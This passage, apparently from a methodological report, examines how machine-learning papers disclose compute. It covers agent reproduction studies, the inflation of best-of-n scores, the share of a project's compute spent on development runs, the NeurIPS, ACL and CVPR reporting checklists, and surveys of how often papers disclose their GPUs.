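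Clear instructions, including some about the hardware, made a large difference. One agent could not install a compatible image-processing library on the H100s. After another agent worked out and wrote down which versions suited that chip, the first agent's model completed all six measurements.

Salunkhe and colleagues needed compute figures to run their study. They set each budget by estimating how much compute the least compute-intensive experiment supporting the paper's main claim would need. They could take this estimate directly from only 20 of the 100 papers and had to work out the rest.

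The agents then used only 1,888 of the 10,208 H100-hours available. Failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average. On the 12 most compute-intensive papers, the agents used just 6% of the budget and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues conclude that compute "does not bind" reproduction.

That holds for these agents and papers, but may not hold generally. The agents often ran the wrong experiment or wrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, so more GPU time would not have helped. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, and stronger agents might get far enough to run out of compute. Tighter budgets can also limit agents. Salunkhe and colleagues cite another test, NatureBench, in which every task had a four-hour limit and 24.4% of failed runs ran short of budget or time.

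The ICML challenge's rules allowed for small budgets. According to Hugging Face, its automated judge gave two points for fully reproducing or refuting a claim and one for a "toy" reproduction at reduced scale. Each entry also had to include a table comparing its own hardware, compute time and cost with those of a full replication. An agent can copy the figures for the full replication from a good compute statement, but otherwise has to estimate them. Limited scale was one of the main reasons many claims remained undecided. Separate teams also reported conflicting results on 242 papers.

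Repeating such tests is itself expensive. Salunkhe and colleagues spent $4,835 running each agent only once per paper, so they can't distinguish small differences between agents from luck. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports a cost of about $832 for one evaluation on PaperBench, an older set of 20 papers for agents to replicate from scratch.

### Results that are too expensive to repeat

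Even a complete compute statement may describe an experiment that almost nobody else can afford to repeat. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing a leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. The report concludes that independent replication is "cost-prohibitive" and that outside researchers therefore cannot examine many technical decisions. Replication studies mostly exclude such expensive work, so their success rates apply mainly to cheaper experiments.

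Researchers can instead repeat the experiment at a smaller scale. This can show whether a method works at that size, but a failure doesn't refute a claim about much larger models. Authors can make small repeats more useful by publishing results for several sizes, including one that an ordinary lab can run. Salunkhe and colleagues relied on such results when they chose the cheapest supporting experiment in each paper.

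Another option is to test the finished model, if its developers release it. Of the 1,029 measurements that Wang and colleagues gave their agents, 398 required only evaluation. Evaluation can confirm the model's score but cannot show that the training described in the paper produced it.

Researchers can also reuse stored results. Klein and colleagues needed the outcomes of a huge number of tuning experiments, which would have taken too much compute to run. They looked up many of the outcomes in published tables and used a simple statistical model to predict others from similar settings. They acknowledge that the predictions may be inaccurate for settings far from any already tried. Others can now use their dataset of 557,100 tuning sequences without spending the CPU time it took to build.

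A lab can also wait until the experiment becomes cheaper, as it did for Pythia-1B. In the meantime, mistaken explanations can go uncorrected. *$100K or 100 Days* gives the example of CLIP, a model that links images with text. Researchers first credited much of its success to its training objective, and it took three years for more controlled experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought.

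Waiting is riskier when the experiment depends on a commercial model. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) repeated a study that had used a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic was about to retire that version, so the team had to finish all runs that used it before the cut-off date.

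## Why report preliminary and failed runs?

Leaving preliminary and failed runs out of a paper can make a method look better than it is, because the best score from many attempts is usually higher than a typical one. It can also make a result seem to have taken far less compute than it did. Readers need the number of attempts to adjust for the selection of the best score, and the total GPU-hours to judge how much compute the result took.

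### The best of many scores

Suppose a team trains a model repeatedly, and the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 1. If the team trains once, it will report 70.0 on average. If it reports only the best of ten runs, the average rises to 71.5, and with a hundred runs to 72.5, even though the method is the same. Much smaller gaps can decide a ranking. Dodge and colleagues noted in *Show Your Work* that the top models on GLUE, a popular set of language tests, could be about a tenth of a percentage point apart.

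Selection can also make the worse method look better. Suppose a rival method has a mean of 71 and the same spread, but the team tries it only five times. Its best score will average 72.2, below the 72.5 that the weaker method reaches with a hundred attempts.

These averages follow from a short calculation. Let F(x) be the probability that one attempt scores x or less. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all n of them score x or less is F(x)^n, and this is also the probability that the best one does. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) uses this to derive the expected best score, where f is the probability density of a single score:

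expected best of n = ∫ x · n · f(x) · F(x)^(n−1) dx

If results follow a bell curve, the best of ten attempts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred is 2.51 above it. Each further attempt adds less, but the total gain is proportional to the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 3 points, reporting the best of ten attempts would add 4.6 points on average.

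In practice nobody knows the true distribution, but a team that keeps its scores can estimate it. Dodge and colleagues proposed this formula:

expected best of n ≈ Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

The sum runs over the recorded scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of recorded runs that scored v or less. The bracket gives the probability that the best of n random draws is exactly v. Suppose five runs scored 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72, and n is 2. Both draws are certain to be 72 or less, and the chance that both are below 72 is (4/5)^2, or 0.64, so 72 is the best score with probability 0.36. Multiplying each score by its probability of being the best and adding the results gives an expected best score of 70.8. By varying n, a team can plot the expected best score against the number of attempts without running anything new.

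The estimate is too low on average because the formula lets the same run come up twice, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. In the example, averaging the best score over the ten possible pairs of different runs gives 71.0 instead of 70.8. The gap widens as n approaches the number of recorded runs. For n = 5, the formula gives 71.6, although the best of the five runs scored 72. Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased alternative and also found that the original method gives poor confidence intervals. One of the original equations also uses n for both the number of attempts and the number of recorded runs. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) repeats the derivation with separate symbols.

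These calculations assume independent attempts, as when a program picks settings at random. A researcher who tunes by hand looks at each result before choosing the next setting, so the formula does not apply to those scores. The number of attempts is still worth reporting, but readers can use it only as a rough guide.

The reason the scores differ also matters. If the runs differ only in their random seed, the extra points are luck, and someone who trains the model once should expect about 70. If they differ in their hyperparameters, the best setting may really be better, and a replicator who copies it can get much of the benefit in one run. But anyone who applies the method to new data may have to search again. Researchers usually choose the best run on one set of data (validation data) and report its score on another (test data). This removes some of the luck from the score but doesn't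 reduce the compute used in the search.

### Rankings that depend on the budget

Researchers working on image generators had already run into this problem. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs a network that produces images with one that tries to tell them from real ones. By 2017 researchers had proposed many versions, often claiming better images. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven of them on four image datasets, using the same network design and a random search over hyperparameters for each. Most versions reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and the top-scoring version depended on how many hyperparameter settings the team allowed for each. They found no evidence that any version consistently beat one from the original 2014 GAN paper, and suggested that reported improvements might come more from compute and tuning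 than from better algorithms. Repeating the comparison would take about 6.85 GPU-years (60,000 GPU-hours) on NVIDIA's P100 chip.

Dodge and colleagues found the same dependence in language processing. An earlier study had concluded that ELMo, a model that turns words into numbers according to their context, worked better when researchers kept it fixed than when they trained it further on the new task. Dodge and colleagues found that this held for budgets between about six hours and one day. With ten days, further training was better, and with under two hours, an older and simpler method beat both. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the original paper had ranked its own model first. Dodge and colleagues had to try about 20 random settings to match that model's published score, but only two to match the simplest baseline's. More tuning raised every model's score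 well above the published figure, and the models' ranking changed with the budget.

If a method wins with a smaller tuning budget than its rival, giving it more attempts will not overturn the result, but when it wins with a larger budget, either the method or the budget could be responsible.

Equal numbers of attempts do not guarantee a fair comparison either. In the comparison of text classifiers described earlier, the neural network took 39 seconds to train and logistic regression took 1.56 seconds, so researchers could train logistic regression 25 times in the time it took to train the neural network once. Researchers also know from experience which settings suit a popular method, and nobody can count the past runs behind that experience. Dodge and colleagues therefore ask authors to report the budget they used rather than equalise it.

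### What a result cost

Finding a result can take about 2,000 times as much compute as the final training run. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, examined the logs from the development of LISA, a model that analyses the grammar and meaning of sentences. The project ran 4,789 jobs over 172 days, ranging from crashes after three minutes to nine-day runs, and used 239,942 GPU-hours. Training the model once takes 120 GPU-hours. At cloud prices of the time, one training run would have cost $52 to $175 and the whole project $103,000 to $350,000.

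Development runs take a smaller share of the compute for large language models, but a far larger amount in total. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, measured the compute and emissions from creating OLMo, a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 813 development runs took 680,000 of the 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41%. They emitted the equivalent of 159 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about half of the 312 tonnes from the final runs.

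*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours used for the later Olmo 3 models, or 82%. It compares this with "~50%" of total compute in the 2025 study, which misstates the earlier result. In that study, development emissions were half of those from the final runs, or a third of the two combined. The increase is therefore steeper than the paper suggests. Development used 0.7 GPU-hours for each GPU-hour of final training in the earlier project and 4.6 in the later one.

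They attribute the increase to the number of training stages, since each stage needs its own experiments. Their figures only partly support this. Development took more than 91% of the compute in each of the stages that turn a finished language model into an assistant or a reasoning model, but these stages used little compute overall. Without them, development would still account for 79% of the GPU-hours. Most of the development compute went to experiments on initial training, the mixture of training data, and mid-training, a later stage that uses selected data.

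The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, puts the final training run at 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek warns that this excludes earlier research and ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes. The figure also appears to exclude the compute for the company's R1 reasoning models, whose abilities DeepSeek transferred to V3 in a final stage listed at 5,000 GPU-hours. If the ratio of total to final-run compute were the same as for Olmo 3, the whole project would have cost about $31 million. DeepSeek's true ratio is unknown, so this estimate only illustrates how far $5.6 million could be from the cost of developing the model.

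Outsiders have had to use financial reports to estimate how OpenAI's research and development compute spending divides between final training runs and everything else. Epoch AI put the 2024 total at $5 billion, combining a reported $3 billion for training with $2 billion for research. The research figure rests on a guess that OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years. Epoch AI then estimated that renting the compute for the final runs of the released models would have cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of the total (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

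That percentage is very uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's inputs range from 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends together give about $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, but even $1.2 billion would leave most of the $5 billion for other work. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took an estimated 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

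A model can also have a smaller final run than another model but take more compute to develop. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that its development probably used more in total. The evidence for the higher total is indirect, since it comes from projected growth in OpenAI's overall spending on research and development compute, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

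### Why the ratios differ so much

The gap between the compute used for listed runs and the project total also varies widely among small academic projects. *IADR* (2026), which trains networks to simulate moving surfaces, lists 284 GPU-hours of training runs and puts the whole project at more than 2,900. *Mesh-Free Convolution* (2026) gives about 140 GPU-hours for its reported experiments and 350 including development runs. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast version of Atari games for training AI agents, itemises about 235 GPU-hours and estimates 500 in total.

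| Project | Final or reported runs | Whole project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (Strubell and colleagues) | 120 GPU-hours (one model) | 239,942 GPU-hours | 2,000 |
| OpenAI in 2024 (Denain and Wu) | $0.48 billion (released models) | $5 billion | 10 |
| *IADR* | 284 GPU-hours (listed runs) | Over 2,900 GPU-hours | Over 10 |
| Olmo 3 (Morrison and colleagues, 2026) | 1.49 million GPU-hours (final runs) | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 5.6 |
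| *Mesh-Free Convolution* | 140 GPU-hours (reported runs) | 350 GPU-hours | 2.5 |
| *JAXtari* | 235 GPU-hours (reported runs) | 500 GPU-hours | 2.1 |
| OLMo (Morrison and colleagues, 2025) | 0.97 million GPU-hours (final runs) | 1.65 million GPU-hours | 1.7 |
| Agent training, original study (He and colleagues) | 47,000 GPU-hours (reported runs) | 48,000 GPU-hours | 1.02 |

Much of the variation comes from what the total is divided by. Strubell and colleagues divide it by one training run of one model. The 284 hours in *IADR* cover the new model and all the models the team compared it with, but the new model alone took 16. Dividing by 16 instead of 284 would raise the ratio from 10 to about 180.

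The totals also cover different kinds of work. OpenAI's $5 billion includes basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models, while the Olmo 3 total excludes 4.9 million hours that other chips spent generating training data. Spending and GPU-hours also differ from FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to keep chips less busy than a final run does, so they account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending. Morrison and colleagues cite this point in 2026 but mistakenly say that it would widen the gap rather than narrow it.

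There are also real differences between projects. Developers usually test ideas on small models before they commit to a large run, which keeps the ratio down when the final run is very large. In Olmo 3, development took its smallest share of compute in initial training, at 68.5%. In a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, the experiments took 65,000 GPU-hours and the final runs under 2,000. He and colleagues limited their tuning by fixing the hyperparameters once, whereas the *IADR* team searched for a new network design and also tuned the rival methods.

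A company that follows others might need fewer experiments, because it can see what has already worked. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this explanation but Z.ai does not. Even the MiniMax result depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share of final runs falls from 22.6% to about 12%.

Some of the variation may reflect poor records, because several of the academic totals are round numbers that look like estimates made at the end of the project. No single multiplier can therefore convert a final-run figure into the whole project's compute.

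### Objections

Someone who repeats an experiment with the original code and settings doesn't need the failed runs, and authors might object to reporting them for that reason. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) reports only the compute a reproduction would require, and acknowledges its preliminary experiments without counting them. A lab with eight GPUs could repeat the *IADR* training runs in about a day and a half, but a single total of 2,900 GPU-hours would suggest 15 days.

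The objection is weaker for someone who wants to use the method on new data. Strubell et al. estimated that tuning LISA for a new dataset would take 24 runs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. That is 24 times the compute of a single training run but only about 1% of the project total, so neither the single-run figure nor the total would have helped with planning. They therefore ask authors to report how sensitive a model is to its hyperparameters as well as how long it takes to train. A description of what failed can save a replicator more time than a count of hours. He et al. list several formulas that fitted their results poorly, so others need not try them.

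Failed runs are also hard to define. A crash after three minutes is clearly a failure, but a run might finish normally with a disappointing score, or succeed and then be left out of the paper for lack of space. Authors can avoid the question by classifying runs as reported if their results appear in the paper and as development otherwise. *Tracing the Evolution of Oracle Bone Characters Across Three Millennia* (2026) uses finer categories, with separate budgets for reproducing baselines, hyperparameter search, and exploratory or failed jobs. Its total is GPU-hours summed over all jobs, with each job counted once, even if a tuning run also supplies a result for the paper.

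Exploratory work shared between projects is harder to account for. DeepSeek had already tested two main parts of V3's design in its previous model, V2. Counting all of that research toward V2 would make V3's compute look low, counting it toward both would count it twice, and any split would be arbitrary. This is a problem for a single paper, but a lab can report its total for a year without dividing it among projects, as the estimates for OpenAI do. A single paper can still state which earlier work it relied on but did not count. DeepSeek named the categories it excluded, so readers at least know that the figure is incomplete.

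Poor records are an obstacle for work that is already finished. *Uncertainty Gates the Gradient* (2026) gives the length of one run to the second, but the authors did not systematically log peak memory, and their checklist answer describes the compute for the appendix experiments only as "additional runtime". This is much less of a problem for future work, because the software that schedules jobs on a cluster usually records when each one starts and stops. Strubell and colleagues could count crashed jobs because the logs included them.

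AI agents that run experiments can produce even fuller records. *Athanor* (2026) describes a 104-hour campaign in which agents researched training methods, and accounts for the 3,315 GPU-hours available. Training took 54%, evaluation 22% and generating samples 17%. The paper also lists the roughly 90 hours that jobs spent starting up. The breakdown is by activity, so someone would still have to mark which runs contributed to the reported results.

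If authors have no exact records, an estimate is better than nothing. In 2026 Morrison and colleagues asked developers to give at least a multiplier, such as "development cost was N times the final training cost". But multipliers are easy to misread. *Stable-Layers* (2026) reports that total compute "exceeded the reported runs by approximately 3×", which could mean the total was three or four times the compute of the reported runs. Its checklist answer gives about 384 GPU-hours for the main run but no hours for the ablations, so a reader cannot work out the total. A rough total in GPU-hours would have been clearer and just as easy to report.

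### Are two separate lines enough?

Authors can answer most of these objections by listing reported compute and development compute separately. A replicator can plan from the reported runs, and a funder can add the two. This takes little extra work. *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) does it in one sentence, giving about 200 GPU-hours for the reported experiments and 300 for the whole project. Readers would still need to know what each figure covers, and lawmakers would still have to decide whether failed runs count toward a legal threshold.

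GPU-hours do not show how many attempts each method received, so two lines don't solve the problem of selection. The *IADR* project used more than 2,600 GPU-hours beyond its listed runs, on architecture searches, baseline tuning and failures. The checklist answer does not split that total between the new model and the baselines. To judge a comparison, readers also need the number of settings tried for each method, how the authors chose them, and ideally all the scores.

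## What do conferences ask authors to disclose?

NeurIPS asks authors to describe their hardware, give the compute for each run and in total, and disclose whether the project needed more than the paper reports. Authors who decline seldom risk rejection. The language-processing conferences have similar rules but ask more about tuning. CVPR, the leading computer-vision conference, tried a mandatory form in 2026 and promised to publish the answers only in aggregate.

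### The NeurIPS checklist, clause by clause

Under item 8 of the NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether their paper gives enough information about the type of compute workers, the memory and the execution time for someone to reproduce each experiment. They choose yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. Klein and colleagues reprint the checklist with their answers. The guidelines under the question call for further disclosure.

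Authors should state whether they used CPUs or GPUs, whether the machines belonged to an internal cluster or a cloud provider, and the relevant memory and storage. The literal wording does not require them to name the chip model, which a reader needs to convert hours into FLOP.

Authors should also give the compute for each individual run and estimate the total. NeurIPS does not prescribe a unit, so they can use GPU-hours, days on a named machine or FLOP. Listing each run is hard when there are many. Klein and colleagues, who may have trained as many as 225 models, gave one total for all of them in their checklist answer.

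Under the last guideline, authors should disclose whether the full project required more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of preliminary or failed runs. They do not have to say how much more, so *Causal Edit Serialization* meets the guideline by acknowledging the extra compute without giving an amount.

This guideline goes beyond the question above it, which covers only what a reproduction needs, and authors differ on what a "yes" covers. *Quantitative Assessment of Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) answers yes. It reports using between one and seven Quadro RTX 8000 GPUs (48 GB each) per run and gives its own model's training time on each dataset. It states that it omits the compute used during preliminary development. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), a paper on deciding when to stop a risky process, also gives the hardware and the time per run, but answers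 no because it lacks a total for the whole project. Counting yes answers would be a poor way to measure disclosure, since the two papers disclose roughly the same things and the stricter reading of the guideline leads to the "no".

### What a "no" costs

Under NeurIPS's official rules, authors risk little by answering "no" on compute. The main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) makes the checklist compulsory but tells reviewers that a "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection, and that authors should generally benefit from being open about limitations. For two other items, whether the abstract matches the results and whether the paper discloses enough to reproduce them, the checklist warns that a "no" "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". Item 8, on compute, has no such warning, and reviewers can choose whether to use the checklist at all.

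The conference's code of ethics adds little pressure to disclose compute. Under the code, every submission should come with enough information to reproduce its results, but a description of the compute is only one way to provide it, alongside code, data and model weights. A team that releases its code could reasonably argue that it has complied without describing its compute.

If a paper is accepted, any "no" becomes public because the checklist is part of the final PDF. The checklist doesn't count toward the page limit, so authors cannot blame a lack of space for an answer with little detail. The checklists of rejected papers stay private unless the authors choose to publish them.

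NeurIPS has stricter rules for disclosing who paid for the compute than for disclosing how much was used. The final version of every accepted paper must list third-party support from the 36 months before submission, including computing hardware and cloud services. A paper may therefore name the company that donated the GPUs without reporting how long they ran.

### The language-processing checklists

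Between 2019 and 2026, the NeurIPS checklist added questions about memory, time, total compute and unreported runs, and dropped its question about the exact number of evaluation runs. The 2026 version also covers how authors chose their hyperparameters, but not how many settings they tried, a number readers need to correct for selection.

In 2021, NAACL, the North American language-processing conference, required authors who ran hyperparameter searches to give the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the range they searched for each hyperparameter, and how they chose the values. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* also covers each model's average run time or estimated energy use. If 100 runs averaged three hours on four GPUs, a reader can calculate that the search took 1,200 GPU-hours. That total leaves out pilot runs whose results aren't in the paper, and readers can't calculate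 it if the authors gave energy use instead of run time.

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main language-processing conferences, now uses a broader list, the *Responsible NLP Research checklist*. It draws largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and on an earlier one based on *Show Your Work*, whose lead author, Dodge, helped to develop the new checklist. Authors should report the number of parameters, the infrastructure and the total computational budget, which can be an estimate. The budget should include experiments that the paper doesn't report, whereas NeurIPS asks authors only to acknowledge that such experiments exist.

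Two further questions cover selection. Authors should report their hyperparameter searches, including those they stopped early or that gave poor results, and say whether each score is from a single run, an average or the best of several. Following this guidance gives readers most of what they need to judge a comparison, even without an exact count of runs.

ACL Rolling Review lets authors answer "no" to its questions, including the one about compute, if they justify the answer or supply the missing information. It rejects submissions without review if they systematically give neither a relevant section nor a justification. It asks reviewers to treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation.

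All these checklists let authors report the figures in any form, which makes papers hard to compare. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* manually audited 240 papers that reported their GPUs and found the details on run times and numbers of runs too inconsistent to turn into a measure of compute used. Checklists can avoid this problem by giving authors fixed fields to fill in.

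### The CVPR form, section by section

CVPR's form has five sections to complete, followed by instructions for counting FLOP. CVPR required only the hardware section and the final declaration, which it expected to take about five minutes.

The hardware section has fields for the CPU model and number of cores, the GPU type, number and memory, the system memory, the storage and the kind of infrastructure. Authors who used several kinds of machine enter the main one. The section has no field for run time or total compute. One workshop paper's completed form is public and shows how little the required part can reveal. It lists one A100 with 80 GB on a shared academic cluster, gives "unknown" for system memory and storage, and leaves the compute fields blank, so a reader cannot tell how long the GPU ran.

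Even the number of GPUs is ambiguous. CVPR's form labels the field only "Number of GPUs", and its later clarification refers to the number of cores and the memory "available". One lab might enter the eight GPUs it used for its main run, while another might enter the 500 in its cluster.

The second section, optional but "highly encouraged", covers the compute needed to reproduce the paper's main result. Authors enter the scores of their method and the strongest baseline (the best rival method in the comparison), along with their own method's model size, training compute and inference compute. They can report compute in FLOP or in "GPU+CPU hours", which adds together two very different kinds of hour. In the project by Klein and colleagues, GPUs would account for under 4% of the combined total. The form has no field for the baseline's compute, so readers cannot tell from the form whether the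 new method scored higher by using more compute.

Authors then divide their compute by the percentage improvement over the baseline. In CVPR's example, a method that takes 1,000 hours improves an image-quality score from 4.85 to 2.01, where lower is better. That is a 58.55% improvement, or about 17 hours per percent of improvement. The ratio depends heavily on how authors express the score. If a method takes 1,000 hours and raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, accuracy improves by 5.6%, at 180 hours per percent. Expressed as a 50% reduction in errors, the same result takes 20 hours per percent and looks nine times as efficient.

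The form's example FLOP calculation appears to contain a mistake. The example has 4 × 10^12 FLOP per forward pass, 50,000 training samples and 100 epochs (passes through the data), which comes to 6 × 10^19 FLOP under the form's formula. The example gives 1.2 × 10^15, which is too low by a factor of exactly 50,000, apparently because whoever wrote it forgot to multiply by the number of samples. An author who copied the pattern would make the same error.

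In the third section, also optional, authors can enter the GPU and CPU hours for the whole project. They can divide the total among training, fine-tuning, hyperparameter search, ablations, failed experiments and other work, and say how many settings they tested. This is more detailed than anything in the checklists, but it doesn't separate the tuning of the new method from the tuning of the methods it is compared with.

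In the fourth section, CVPR invites authors to upload their logs from Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs. CVPR supplied a program that removes names, file paths and other identifying details but leaves the technical measurements. The logs can show how busy the GPUs were, so they are the only part of the submission that anyone could use to check the authors' estimates. In the last section, authors confirm that their information is accurate and can add comments.

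### Confidentiality, refusals and awards

CVPR kept authors' answers about compute from reviewers and area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers, and promised that the figures would not affect acceptance. Its guidelines name a separate Compute Reporting Committee as the group that could see the answers, while its clarification names the program chairs, who run the review process. Giving the program chairs access separates the answers less fully from the review process, but neither arrangement lets reviewers mark a paper down for using too much or too little compute.

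CVPR required authors to submit the form, but three weeks before the deadline for supplementary materials it said that those who could not or preferred not to report their compute could explain why in the comments. Acceptable reasons included a lack of time to gather records, proprietary constraints, competition and institutional policy, which cover almost anyone who wants to refuse. The explanations could still be useful, because they show the organisers why people withhold compute figures, which they can't learn from a paper that just omits them.

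Awards gave authors a reason to do more than the minimum. Authors who completed the first three sections and the declaration could win an "Efficient CVPR" badge or a "Compute Gold Star", and those who also uploaded good logs could become a "Compute Transparency Champion". The two efficiency awards relied largely on compute per unit of improvement, which gave authors an incentive to choose a weak baseline or a flattering metric and to underestimate their hours. The committee planned to compare similar tasks and use other criteria, which could limit this, but it had little means of checking the hours without logs.

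CVPR said it would publish only anonymised, aggregated results and permanently delete the links between forms and papers six months after the conference. The conference was in June 2026, so the deletion is due in December. After that, nobody will be able to compare a form with its paper's compute statement, or use the forms to study which papers others later replicated.

### Public or confidential?

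| Information | NAACL, 2021 | ACL Rolling Review | NeurIPS, 2026 | CVPR form, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes, with memory | Required, with memory |
| Time or compute per run | Average time, or energy | No | Yes | Main model only, optional |
| Total compute | No | Yes, for all experiments | Estimate | Optional |
| Unreported runs | No | Part of the total | Only whether there were any | Hours, optional |
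| Number of runs | Exact number | No exact count | No | Settings tested, optional |

The CVPR form is almost no help to someone replicating a particular paper, because CVPR publishes only averages and trends, not figures for individual papers. The NeurIPS checklist is more useful to them despite its weak enforcement, because whatever authors disclose appears in the paper. Other researchers can also compare the published figures with the code and point out mistakes.

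An important advantage of the form for policy is that it covers rejected papers. CVPR 2026 received 16,092 submissions and accepted 4,071, according to the newsletter writer mlhonk (2026) in *61. CVPR 2026 Recap*, so about three-quarters of the forms would belong to papers that never appeared in the main proceedings. A study of published papers can't show whether authors with more GPUs are more likely to have papers accepted, because it has no rejected papers to compare. CVPR planned to look for this relationship and hoped the evidence could support public programmes that provide compute to poorly resourced institutions. But only the hardware fields were compulsory, so the form is better suited to showing what machines people had than how much compute they used.

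A conference could get both benefits by collecting the forms confidentially during review, then publishing those of accepted papers. NeurIPS already handles funding this way, requiring a funding statement only in the final version. Reviewers would not see the figures before deciding, and replicators would have them in a standard format. Companies with competitive concerns would probably still use the opt-out, but their refusals would be public.

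### CVPR 2027

CVPR does not appear to have announced whether it will continue the form. Its 2027 guidelines mention no compute form in their summaries of changes and of reasons for rejecting a paper without review, so the pilot may have lapsed. The guidelines introduce a compulsory statement on the use of language models, and papers without one face rejection without review.

If CVPR has dropped the form, a lack of results is unlikely to be the reason. CVPR planned to present highlights at the conference in June, and mlhonk described the main finding that month, well before the 3 September call for papers. CVPR announced the release of the full report on 28 October, less than two weeks before the 10 November abstract deadline.

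## How much do authors disclose, and what have the figures shown?

By 2025, about half the papers at the main language-processing conferences gave the model and number of GPUs used, up from about 15% in 2020. Far fewer report run times. When one team asked authors how many GPUs they had used, nearly half gave a higher number than their paper had. Papers that report more GPUs tend to be accepted and cited somewhat more often, but no study has shown that the GPUs are the reason.

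### How many papers name their hardware

Hao and colleagues gathered 34,828 accepted papers from eight machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2022 and 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "large language model" and identified 5,889 papers on foundation models. They added 628 papers rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, then extracted hardware details from the PDFs.

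*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* describes a similar exercise with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on papers from the language-processing conferences ACL, EMNLP and NAACL.

| Share of papers that give | Hao and colleagues, 2022–2024 | Language-processing papers, 2020 | Language-processing papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU model | 24.2% | About 30% | 57% |
| GPU count | 16.5% | – | – |
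| Both model and count | – | About 15% | 49% |
| Any GPU time | 12.9% | – | – |

The first column needs explaining because Hao and colleagues also put the share of papers naming a GPU type at 16.8%. They seem to have mislabelled the counts. They list 1,096 papers for GPU type and 1,608 for GPU memory, which are 16.8% and 24.7% of 6,517. Elsewhere they report 16.5% for GPU count and 24.2% for GPU type, which are the same two counts divided by 6,640, the total before they removed 123 duplicates. The second pair of labels is more plausible, since authors in the language-processing study also named a GPU model more often than they gave the number of GPUs.

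The rates are probably too low, but the published check on the extraction doesn't show by how much. Hao and colleagues tested it on 312 papers whose authors they had surveyed. They write that human readers found GPU counts in 172 of the PDFs and GPT-4o mini found them in 116, which would mean the model missed a third. But 172 is almost certainly the number of papers in which the model found no count, because authors gave a GPU count for 288 of the papers in the survey, and 288 minus 116 is 172. The figures for GPU type and GPU hours follow the same pattern: dividing the reported number of PDFs that contained the information by the number of survey answers gives exactly the stated "missing rate".

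Hao and colleagues later compare the GPU counts in 140 of the PDFs with the authors' own accounts, so at least 140 PDFs must have contained a count. The model missed at least 24 of those. If it missed the same share across all the papers, roughly 20% or more gave a GPU count, rather than 16.5%.

The language-processing study is better evidence that Hao and colleagues' rates are too low. It found that about 30% of papers named a GPU model even in 2020, the year with the lowest share. Most of the papers that Hao and colleagues studied (86%) were also about language. The language-processing researchers checked their extraction against 400 hand-labelled papers. On a scale where 1 means no misses and no false finds, it scored 0.93 for GPU models and 0.88 for getting both the model and the number of GPUs exactly right. Hao and colleagues, by contrast, had GPT-4o mini choose from a list of GPU types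 that left out the H100.

Some papers have no GPUs to disclose. In the survey, 24 of the 312 had used only other hardware, such as CPUs or Google's TPU chips, and a team that only sends questions to a commercial model may need just a laptop. Both studies count such papers as non-disclosing, so their figures make authors look less forthcoming than they are.

Hao and colleagues suggest that weak conference rules contribute to the gap, because conferences that ask about compute tend to have higher disclosure rates. This evidence is thin because four of the eight conferences share one checklist, leaving only five sets of rules to compare, and the conferences also differ in subject.

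### What authors said when asked

The survey ran from September to December 2024, and 229 first authors answered for 312 papers. For 140 of those papers, both the paper and the survey response included a GPU count. The survey count was higher than the paper's for 65 papers (46%), lower for 21 (15%), and the same for 54 (39%).

Respondents said that some of the extra GPUs may have been used for experiments that the paper left out. They also said that authors often ran experiments on several set-ups and described only the one that produced most of their results.

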